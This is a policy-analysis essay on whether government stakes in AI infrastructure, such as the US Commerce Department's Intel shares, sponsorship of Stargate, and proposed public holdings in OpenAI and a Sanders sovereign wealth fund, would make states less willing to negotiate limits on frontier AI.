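# Governments as co-investors in AI infrastructure, and their willingness to limit frontier AI

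## Government stakes in AI and the limits they might affect

Since 2025 a growing number of governments have become investors in artificial intelligence (AI). Some have bought shares in chipmakers. Others lend to the builders of data centres, commit years in advance to renting computing time, or offer public land with a power connection. The same governments must decide whether to restrict frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training of their successors) and whether to negotiate such restrictions with one another. Critics of public investment suspect that a government with money in the industry will be reluctant to restrict it.

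### Chips, buildings and power

AI infrastructure consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house and cool them, and the electricity supply. Frontier models need so much of it because training adjusts a model against enormous quantities of text and other data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. To finish in a reasonable time, companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips, packed close together so that data passes quickly between them. These chips run hot, and cooling them takes more power. The power needed for a frontier training run has roughly doubled every year.

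Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Few countries can host many gigawatts. US AI data centres together may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of US generation, but half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

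Chips also age fast, so leaving them idle is expensive for their owners. In Epoch AI's model, a typical one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, rising to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Under the model's assumptions, electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of the yearly cost, so an idle data centre costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, but a chip left idle through a two-year pause loses a large part of its working life.

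### How a state acquires a stake

A co-investor state is one that puts money, guaranteed purchases, land, energy or political sponsorship into AI infrastructure alongside private firms. This definition is wider than "State-Corporate Fusion", the label that *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) gives to governments with a large presence in private markets through investment funds and state-owned enterprises, because it includes states that tie themselves to the industry without owning any of it.

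Shares are the simplest financial tie between a government and a company. An owner of 10 per cent of a company has a claim on 10 per cent of its profits and assets, and sometimes a say in its decisions, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Financial ownership and influence over decisions do not always go together. The US government's holding in the chipmaker Intel carries no board seat, while its "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives it a veto over certain business decisions but no economic ownership.

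A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the share price rises above that level, the state can buy below the market price and profit; if it falls, the state doesn't buy. Many recent US government holdings are warrants that came with loans, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Datta, in *Evaluating a new tool*, explains that a lender can lose everything but can get back at most its principal and interest, so warrants give taxpayers some of the gain in return for the risk. Congress insisted on warrants when it rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and the government made about $300 million on them. Warrants give their holder plenty to gain from an industry's growth and little to lose in a slump.

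A grant gives the state no claim on the recipient, so the state loses nothing more if AI investments later fall in value. Tax relief works in much the same way. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, cites an estimate that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the US budget $19 billion in 2025. A loan ties the treasury to the borrower until the last repayment. A guarantee does too, but the treasury pays only if the borrower defaults, so governments can give guarantees easily and underestimate the risk.

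Builders of AI infrastructure can borrow against purchase commitments, which are promises to buy computing time or AI services in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) analyses a private example, in which the AI developer Anthropic agreed to lease chips for five years. Because of that promise, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them out, and Anthropic's payments service the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deployment, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Most of the debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75 per cent interest, compared with 8.5 per cent for the unbacked part, though some of that gap reflects the order in which lenders are repaid. A government can act as either the promised customer or the guarantor, and so help raise tens of billions of dollars while spending almost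 nothing at the start.

The remaining ties involve little or no public capital:

- A share of sales revenue. The US government owns no part of the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, CSIS notes, but it takes a portion of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for allowing the sales. Its receipts then depend on the very exports that a stricter control would stop.
- Land and energy. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* sets out faster grid connections, targeted support on electricity prices and protected land for data centres.
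- Sponsorship. The US president launched Stargate, a $500 billion private data-centre venture, at the White House, and Chen points out that the project involves no public funds. What a sponsor has at risk is its reputation.

Because these ties differ so much, this section distinguishes a state's financial stake in AI from its reliance on AI. Its financial stake is what its accounts would lose if AI chips, data centres or AI companies lost value. Its reliance is its need for AI systems to keep working and improving because its army, agencies or economic plans depend on them. To compare states of different sizes, one can calculate a stake ratio by dividing the loss that a given limit would cause a treasury by the government's annual revenue. A $5 billion loss gives a ratio of 5 per cent for a government that collects $100 billion a year, and 0.1 per cent for one that collects $5 trillion.

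### Release controls, export controls and development limits

A limit is a binding restriction on frontier AI. A release control restricts who may use a finished model, or when. An export control restricts the sale of chips to foreigners or their access to models. A development limit restricts the training of more capable models, for instance through a pause or a compute cap. A compute cap sets a maximum on the computation that goes into one model or on the number of advanced chips that one holder may run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could enforce a development limit at home. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, only those that submit to oversight could carry out risky runs, and access to the latest chips would depend on taking part.

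A state may accept one limit and refuse another, since different limits hurt different investors. A release control costs the model's developer some sales, but the chips can still run something else. An export control on chips hurts chipmakers and data centres abroad. Owners of domestic data centres might even gain if the control makes chips easier to buy at home.

The effect of development limits on government stakes is harder to predict. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the top frontier laboratories, and Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing spending at the three developers with available figures. A ceiling on the size of training runs would therefore leave most existing chips in use. However, Epoch AI also expects that the leading laboratories' share of computing power could grow a good deal within a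 few years. The price of an AI company's shares also depends on the growth that investors expect, which a development limit would reduce, so a shareholder could lose heavily even if every data centre in the country stayed busy.

### Four ways a stake could make a state refuse

One testable claim is that holding a stake in AI infrastructure makes a state less willing to negotiate limits on frontier AI. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) warns that a state that part-owns a company "may become less willing to investigate it aggressively". *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company the government backs. Both pieces argue from incentives and concern domestic rules, which a government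 can relax when it likes. An agreement with other governments is harder to undo once the value of the state's holdings starts to fall, so any such reluctance should be stronger there.

Most obviously, a government with a stake in AI may hesitate to impose limits that would lose it money. Datta gives the hypothetical example of Intel designing a cutting-edge chip. The US government's shareholding would then gain from exports to China, despite a long-standing bipartisan policy of limiting them. However, Fortune (2026), drawing on research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that US budget rules record a share purchase as spending and have very little mechanism for recognising returns. Under those rules, a fall in the share price would embarrass officials more than it would strain the budget. The financial pressure should be stronger where a state pays for public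 services from its investment fund.

A stake can also set one part of a government against another. CSIS notes that the state's role as investor in one company may conflict with its role as regulator of the whole industry, and gives export controls as an example. The investing office has a particular company to look after and will hear about any rule that threatens it. This could matter even when the sum is trivial for the treasury, because the office would still defend its project. Kalash proposes holding any shares in a separate public fund, away from the ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI, with voting rights capped or suspended. If the conflict is real, states with this separation should resist limits less than states without it.

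A state can rely on AI without investing in it, though investment and reliance tend to grow together. Which limits this reliance affects depends on what the state relies on. An army that uses today's models could keep using them under a cap on training better ones, and an exemption for government users would spare it most of the effects of a release control. A state has much more to lose from a development limit if its growth forecasts assume better models every year, or its defence plans assume that it stays ahead of a rival.

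Finally, a state that has signed contracts as a customer or guarantor may find that a limit puts it in breach or makes it pay. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure in the Anthropic deal is $29 billion, and a government in its place could end up owing that much because of a restriction it had agreed to. Chen describes a US programme that can use loans, guarantees, equity and political risk insurance to support American-equipped data centres in other countries. A later control on chip exports could cut off sites that Washington had helped to finance. Contracts do expire, and negotiators can exempt existing ones, but exempting them weakens the limit.

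### Three ways ownership could make limits easier

Ownership may also lead a government to want limits sooner, by helping it understand the risks sooner. An owner can learn things that a regulator has to ask for, such as what a company is building, how fast, and what worries its engineers. How much the government learns depends on the terms of its stake. Kalash recommends a passive holding, with no board seat if possible, to guard against conflicts of interest, but this also gives the state little inside knowledge.

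A government can also slow assets it owns without passing a law or defending one in court. Datta recounts that during the Great Depression the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US federal agency that put capital into failing banks, used its voting rights to cap pay and replace company officers. A state with a veto over a data-centre operator could in principle stop a training run in the same way. It would then bear part of the cost, whereas private shareholders would bear all of it if a regulator stopped the run. A larger holding therefore makes a halt easier to order but more expensive for the state.

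The third consideration is long-run value. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) hold trillions in exposure to frontier AI and also own shares in nearly every large company. If a badly controlled model damaged banks, hospitals or power grids, such an owner would lose on its other holdings, so it has reason to give up some AI profit to prevent that. This reasoning applies much less to a state whose investment is concentrated in chips than to a fund that owns a slice of the whole economy.

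### What evidence would count

The claim that government stakes in AI make states less willing to limit it would gain support if a state opposed limits more strongly after it invested, if states with high stake ratios refused limits that similar states without stakes accepted, or if records showed an investing office overruling a regulator. The evidence would be especially strong if the limits a state refused were those that threatened its particular kind of stake. For example, a general dislike of regulation would not easily explain why a state that depends partly on chip revenue resists export controls but is indifferent to release controls.

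Two things would count against the claim that a stake in AI makes a government less willing to limit it. A government with a stake might restrict its own holdings at substantial cost, or governments without stakes might refuse limits just as firmly. If a government accepts a limit that barely affects its assets, that is weak evidence either way.

Two other explanations could produce the same pattern. First, governments that see AI as a race with a rival are likely both to invest in it and to reject limits on it, with neither causing the other. Evidence that a government rejected limits before it invested would support this explanation. Second, a government can lose a lot from a fall in AI companies' share prices even if it owns none of the shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that a handful of large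 technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. A slump in those shares would hurt tax receipts and pensions, so the question is how much a public stake adds to a government's existing reluctance to limit AI.

Research on pollution rules suggests how to test whether public ownership affects regulation. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two US environmental laws and found that government-owned ones broke the rules significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized. It attributes this partly to the political cost to a regulator of punishing a fellow agency. But *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* (Earnhart and Jacobson), a study of effluent violations, found mostly that government-owned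 facilities respond more strongly to regulators than private ones do. The effect of public ownership is therefore disputed even when many facilities under the same law can be compared. Governments also own those facilities outright, whereas minority holdings are common in AI. Frontier AI has far fewer governments and limits to compare, so the best available comparisons are of one state before and after it invested, and of AI with older industries in which states were owners and treaty negotiators at the same time.

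## The US government, Stargate and Intel

The US government has endorsed Stargate, a plan to build data centres for the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, but owns none of it. It does own a large stake in Intel, a chipmaker that had not sought a government shareholder. If AI companies had to slow down, the main risks to the government would be embarrassment over Stargate and a financial loss on its Intel shares.

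### Sponsoring Stargate

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX planned to invest $500 billion in the project.

Stargate's funding is private, as Chen noted. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), SoftBank will own the computing hardware at two of the seven sites and Oracle at the other five. All seven will serve OpenAI. The closest thing to a federal subsidy is probably the tariff exemption for computer equipment, which any company that imports servers can use.

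The government gave Stargate publicity and promised to clear obstacles. Trump declared a national energy emergency the day before the launch, and in July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to open federal land to them. Both measures were for the whole industry, so it is hard to say how much Stargate gained from them.

States, rather than the federal government, grant some of the approvals that matter most to Stargate. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Texas approved 620 gas engines, with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts, for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. An earlier permit for 709 megawatts had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas had only just resumed approving such plants after a two-month pause, and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, campaigned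 on pausing all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards. Three of Stargate's seven sites are in Texas, and they account for 4.4 gigawatts of planned capacity, nearly half the total. A long pause there could delay OpenAI's next models even if the White House opposed it.

### What the Stargate companies have built so far

Epoch AI expects the seven sites to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, which is close to New York City's peak power demand. They could run the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly equal to the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

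Most of Stargate is still under construction. On 17 April 2026 only the site in Abilene, Texas, was operating, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts, with about four of its eight buildings in use. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter. Most of the other sites had late-2028 completion dates, and satellite images of several showed little more than foundations. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, last updated in September 2026, still lists the New Mexico site as under construction and due in late 2028. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took on a 900-megawatt site next door. Lordstown, Ohio, which hosts the smallest site, has banned any further data centres.

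A training limit imposed soon would therefore affect planned buildings much more than finished ones. It would still hurt the companies badly, because they have signed contracts and every site has the same tenant. The federal government would lose some tax revenue and have to explain why a project launched at the White House had stalled.

Past experience suggests that this kind of embarrassment can be out of proportion to the money involved. CSIS notes that Republicans attacked the Obama administration over Solyndra, a company that failed after receiving a federal loan guarantee, but ignored the loan guarantees that had helped Tesla under the same programme. The comparison is imperfect because Solyndra had formal federal backing and Stargate doesn't. Unlike a shareholder, a sponsor can also distance itself from a project by no longer mentioning it.

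### How Commerce got its Intel shares

Intel is the only US-headquartered company that can make advanced chips, according to CSIS, and US chip designers such as Nvidia rely on factories in Taiwan. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to pay for more domestic production. In November 2024 Intel signed a grant agreement with the Commerce Department that would pay it as its factory projects reached milestones.

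On 7 August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*). Trump objected to Tan's ties to China. Tan went to the Oval Office four days later. Calcalist reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended, and that Trump asked how Tan planned to turn the company around. Lutnick later said Tan had already told him he did not want the CHIPS Act money, though neither man explained why.

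Commerce then asked for shares in return for the grants. Court papers, first reported by WIRED and summarised in Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026), include Intel's notes of a call between its chief financial officer and David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer. Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. He urged the company to consider how useful the administration's goodwill could be, for instance in its dealings with customers. According to the board's minutes, the directors found the terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later.

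The papers come from a shareholder lawsuit filed in Delaware federal court in April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Richard Paisner, the shareholder, alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The notes are good evidence of the tone of the call, since Intel wrote them, but they don't settle how much choice the board had.

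### The terms

Intel (2025) announced the deal on 22 August as a purchase of 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, equal to 9.9 per cent of the company. No new money was involved. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it sent to the US securities regulator about the agreement, breaks the payment down as follows:

- $5.695 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants, for 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each.
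- $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for the US government, for 158.7 million shares at $20 each.

The two sums total $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 a share. Trump said that day that the country had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. The 9.9 per cent seems to be based on the roughly 4,377 million shares that existed before the deal. With the new shares included, the government's stake was nearer 9 per cent.

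Only the CHIPS Act block changed hands when the deal closed on 27 August 2025. Intel put the Secure Enclave block in escrow, where a third party holds the shares until Commerce has paid for them. If some of the money never arrives, Commerce still receives half of the remaining shares for free, and Intel cancels the other half. For example, if the programme ended with $1 billion unpaid, Commerce would get 25 million of the corresponding 50 million shares for free.

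Commerce also gave up some of its grant conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing lists them, including the project milestones and Commerce's right to a percentage of the cash that each project earned above set thresholds. Intel still cannot spend the award money on dividends or share buybacks, and still faces restrictions on expanding in certain foreign countries. Before the deal, Commerce could withhold money if Intel failed to build. Afterwards, it had already paid out most of the money and stood to gain from any rise in Intel's share price, whether or not it was related to American factories.

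The deal came with a warrant for a further 240.5 million shares at $20, about 5 per cent of the enlarged company. Commerce can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, and it expires after five years. The warrant works more like a fine for selling the factories than the usual bet on growth. The fine rises with the share price, and at about $58.50 a share, Commerce could make roughly $9 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

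### What a shareholder without a board seat can do

Commerce has no board seat, and it must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends and against all others. It can vote freely if a proposal would break the agreement, interfere with Intel's obligations under it, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. For example, Commerce could vote against a shareholder proposal to pull out of Secure Enclave even if the board supported it.

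Commerce has little power to restrain Intel as a shareholder, because it has promised to vote with the existing management on most subjects. Intel makes processors and runs chip factories, so its board would not be the first to hear about a worrying frontier model.

Intel told investors in the same filing that having the government as a shareholder carried risks:

- The government's interests might differ from those of other shareholders, and its power over laws and regulations, combined with its shares, might put off companies that would otherwise do deals with Intel.
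- Foreign governments might apply subsidy rules to Intel, which made 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States.
- A court, Congress or a later administration might decide that the deal was unauthorised.
- Commerce had bound only itself, and no other agency or branch of government had promised to support the deal or refrain from challenging it.

Commerce's promise covers only its own conduct as a shareholder, so Congress can still pass laws that hurt Intel. The conflict of interest inside Commerce is harder to dismiss, because the department owns the shares and also houses the bureau that licenses chip exports, and Lutnick is in charge of both. Kalash's separate fund would rule out this kind of arrangement.

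### What the holding is worth

The Commerce Department's Intel shares rose sharply in value over ten months, then lost most of that gain in less than five. The table shows the value of all 433.3 million shares at the price on each date.

| Date | Intel share price | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 24 April 2026 | about $83 | about $36 billion |
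| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | about $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | about $24 billion |
| 4 December 2026 | about $58.50 | about $25 billion |

The April value comes from Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), and the June and November figures come from Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026). The December price is an estimate based on a close of $63.06 on 3 December (International Business Times, *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains*, 2026) and a fall of more than 7 per cent by the next day's close (the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！*, 2026).

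These values overstate the government's position because they include the shares in escrow. The 274.6 million shares that Commerce received at closing were worth about $16 billion in early December, and it has since received some of the escrowed shares. Commerce also could not have sold at the record high, because the agreement barred any sale until 27 August 2026, two months later. The agreement now allows sales only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells the shares to many investors.

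Intel had promised the escrowed shares at $20 each, so the promise became more expensive as its share price rose. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) records a loss of $13.6 billion on those shares for the first half of the year, out of a total net loss of $15.1 billion.

Intel's share price fell 60 per cent from June to November, and the US government's holding lost about $37 billion, or around 0.7 per cent of one year's federal revenue. Few AI limits would plausibly cut the price that much, so the fall is a decent test of how much the money matters to Washington. Phillips argues that the government can withstand such a fall because it paid for the shares with grants and does not rely on them to pay its bills. That seems right, and it suggests that the government's own finances would give it little reason to refuse a limit.

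The gain is small next to the federal budget, but it may matter politically. On 2 July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The paper gain at the record close was about $52 billion. Having quoted the profit on television, Trump has a reason to dislike anything that reduces it.

The sell-off on 4 December also connected Intel with Stargate. International Business Times attributes it mainly to a report that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Stargate's only tenant, had been stuck at around $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 per cent below the company's own target. Investors worried that OpenAI's slowdown would mean less spending on data centres. A Senate hearing on chip smuggling had also revived fears of tighter US limits on chip exports. The government's Intel shares lost about $2 billion that day, partly because of the OpenAI report and partly, it seems,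 because investors thought an export control had become more likely. Weak jobs figures and worries about interest rates came at the same time, so the share of the loss caused by export fears cannot be determined.

The effect on the government's Intel stake would depend on the type of limit. Restricting the release of one company's model would barely affect Intel. A cap on training might reduce orders for its data-centre chips, a business that grew 78 per cent in the latest quarter, according to Phillips. Export controls could hurt more because Intel sells so much abroad, although rules that pushed customers towards American factories would help it.

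### The call before the August 2026 share sale

In August 2026 Intel prepared to sell $15 billion of new shares, its first such sale since 1971, to pay for AI projects that include a delayed factory in Ohio. Tan called Lutnick before announcing the sale. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Lutnick approved of the idea and that the government chose not to buy any of the new shares. One of those people said the sale had since grown to $20 billion. Intel and Commerce declined to comment.

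The sale reduced the government's percentage stake in Intel. The stake was about 8.6 per cent before the sale began, based on the 5,044 million shares Intel already had in July.

Intel's summary of the 2025 agreement mentions no right for Commerce to approve new share issues, but Tan seems to have called Lutnick anyway. This may simply have been what any chief executive would do before a sale that dilutes the largest shareholder, and the government's easy agreement suggests it wasn't trying to use its influence. But Lutnick also heads the department that licenses chip exports and pays out the remaining Secure Enclave money, and he serves a president who had demanded Tan's resignation a year earlier. The holding is passive in the sense that Commerce is restricted in how it votes, but that doesn't tell us much about how Intel's managers behave around it.

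The call shows the government's influence over Intel. The worry for AI limits is that Intel might also influence the government. Tan can evidently reach the commerce secretary by phone, and could use that access to complain about a proposed export rule. Only a case of Commerce softening or delaying such a rule for Intel's sake would show that this access matters, and a friendly conversation about a share sale falls far short of that.

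### Other federal holdings

CSIS counted $10 billion that the US government has committed in exchange for shares in private companies, most of it for Intel. Outside chips, the government has focused on minerals. The Defense Department is the largest shareholder in MP Materials, with 15 per cent of the company, which operates the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Nearly every US defence system needs rare earths, so this holding would probably keep its value if governments limited frontier AI.

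Nuclear power is more exposed to a cap on AI training. In October 2025 the government signed an agreement with the reactor builder Westinghouse and two partners to start building $80 billion worth of reactors by 2030. CSIS links the nuclear expansion to AI's demand for electricity, so a cap would weaken part of the case for expanding. The government's role in the agreement resembles its role in Stargate, but it has promised more practical help, with financing, land and permits.

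## Proposals for public ownership of shares in AI companies

The US government owns shares in chipmakers and mining companies but in no company that trains frontier models. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed giving the public a stake in the AI laboratories. The proposals ranged from a voluntary gift of 5 per cent to a compulsory transfer of half, and none has taken effect. Such a stake would expose public money to limits on frontier AI much more than the Intel shares do, because a rule that delays a model directly cuts its developer's revenue.

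### OpenAI's offer and Trump's response

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas. The fund would hold diversified long-term assets and pay the returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that as machines do more of the work, income shifts from wages to the machines' owners, so spreading ownership would limit inequality.

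At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading US developer to put the same percentage of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

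The US government couldn't simply repeat the Intel deal, which turned grants that Congress had already funded into shares. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for selling them and spending the proceeds.

Altman presents the offer as a way to share the gains from AI, but it could also serve OpenAI's own interests. When news of the offer broke, OpenAI was waiting for the government's approval to release its newest model widely. In Patterson and Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that OpenAI's finances are weak and that a government shareholder would reassure investors before a stock-market listing, because they would expect Washington to steer contracts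 to the company. Kalash points out that giving up a small stake may cost a company less than antitrust action or punitive rules.

Trump had warmed to the idea in June, telling reporters on the 5th that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that people would like AI better if they profited from it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He had voluntary stakes in mind. His officials disagreed about where to put the shares. Bessent at the Treasury favoured Trump Accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children, while Lutnick at Commerce preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor reporting summarised in *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026). Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in either.

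The talks had produced nothing public by the end of the summer. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 28 August that the White House had released no details as of July, and no deal seems to have followed in the autumn.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic has been less receptive to a government stake. Trump said in June that he had spoken to "all of them", but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic and the White House had never discussed one.

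Anthropic ties its economic proposals to the unemployment rate, which was 4.3 per cent when it published them in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening existing investment accounts to more people and letting them hold a wider range of assets if the rate reaches 5 per cent. Sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing appear only in a scenario of "unprecedented" unemployment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic AI Disruptions* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested paying for long-term income support by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax.

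Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund, which overstates what Anthropic has said. Anthropic included such funds in an earlier list of economic policy ideas, but noted that the ideas weren't necessarily its own positions.

### India and Sarvam AI

India's government gives domestic AI developers money and access to computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, and Kalash mentions reports that it could receive a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Other governments could do the same, because many that can't afford a large shareholding can offer computing time. India also wants a capable model of its own, so a limit on training would probably worry it more for that reason than for financial ones.

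### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. The bill would make AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to leave the government owning 50 per cent of each. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, leaving its existing owners with half. Companies that issued more shares later, for instance to pay staff, would owe the fund an equal number.

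The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, large AI data centres, AI chips and related hardware, or advanced robots. Models would count if their training used at least 10^25 calculations, about a tenth as many as a recent frontier training run. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. The fund would therefore own half of much of the US AI industry. Sanders's Senate office bases the $7 trillion figure in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* on that stake.

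A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose the fund's board members. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

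Sanders says the public must be able to "slow it down", but the bill would give the fund only limited power to slow frontier AI. With half the votes, the fund could block decisions that need shareholder approval, such as mergers, but couldn't force a decision. Managers don't normally ask shareholders before they start a training run, and if the fund held half the board seats, an evenly split board couldn't order them to stop one. The fund would have the most influence where managers need the board's consent, for example to sign a large contract for computing power.

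The second weakness is a ban on using the votes to coordinate competing companies. Making OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pause together looks a lot like coordination, and a company that paused alone would mostly lose customers to the others. The commission could argue that a safety pause isn't "competitive conduct" covered by the ban. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since all the fund's representatives would pursue the same goals. If the ban can't be enforced, the votes would be more effective for limiting AI than one would expect from the text.

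Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no evidence that it would pass soon. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

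### The Alaska Permanent Fund as a model

Altman and Sanders both point to Alaska, which has put surplus oil revenue into its Permanent Fund since 1976. The fund holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The payments vary widely. Sanders's bill lists $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Sanders's fund would pay a dividend like Alaska's but wouldn't spread risk as Alaska's fund does. It would start with shares in AI companies and couldn't sell them. Alaska invests money from oil in a broad mix of assets, so its dividend doesn't follow the share prices of oil companies. Norway's fund also grew out of petroleum revenue, as the Hoover Institution notes in its critique of the Sanders plan.

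Sanders's office expects a first payment of more than $1,000 a person, based on 5 per cent of the fund's value. The payments would total $350 billion a year, or between 6 and 7 per cent of federal revenue. The money would have to come from the companies' dividends, and Sanders admits that many AI companies aren't profitable yet. If the payments began, a 30 per cent fall in AI shares would cut them by about $300 a person. Voters would notice the cut, and if a limit on AI had caused it, they might blame the limit.

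### Whether a share would weaken oversight

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* applied the conflict-of-interest argument to a decision the White House was facing at the time about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have "a vested interest" when it made that decision.

The strength of that interest would depend on the size of the share. If a limit cut OpenAI's value by 30 per cent, a 5 per cent holding would lose about $13 billion, a stake ratio of roughly 0.25 per cent. The government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, and 5 per cent of what remains adds only about 4 points to that claim. A small passive share therefore adds little to a government's existing financial reasons to protect the industry. This argument is weaker while OpenAI makes losses, because a company without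 profits pays little corporation tax, but its shares are already worth a lot. The shares would also have a public price after a listing, and Trump has shown with Intel that he likes to quote share prices.

The reply fails for the Sanders fund, which would lose about $2.1 trillion in the same 30 per cent fall, or 40 per cent of a year's federal revenue, although the immediate loss to the budget would be much smaller because the fund couldn't sell. Sanders argues that voting shares let the public block harmful projects, which a regulator may lack the power to do. But the bill can provide enough votes for this only by creating a very large financial stake, and the commissioners would have to vote knowing that blocking a project might reduce everyone's dividend.

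Scenarica's newsletter essay *The Shareholder's Brake* argues that states nearly always favored their interests as owners when they owned companies they also regulated. One of its examples is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, but Datta recounts that the agency also used its votes to cap pay at the banks it supported, so the pattern is less consistent than the essay suggests.

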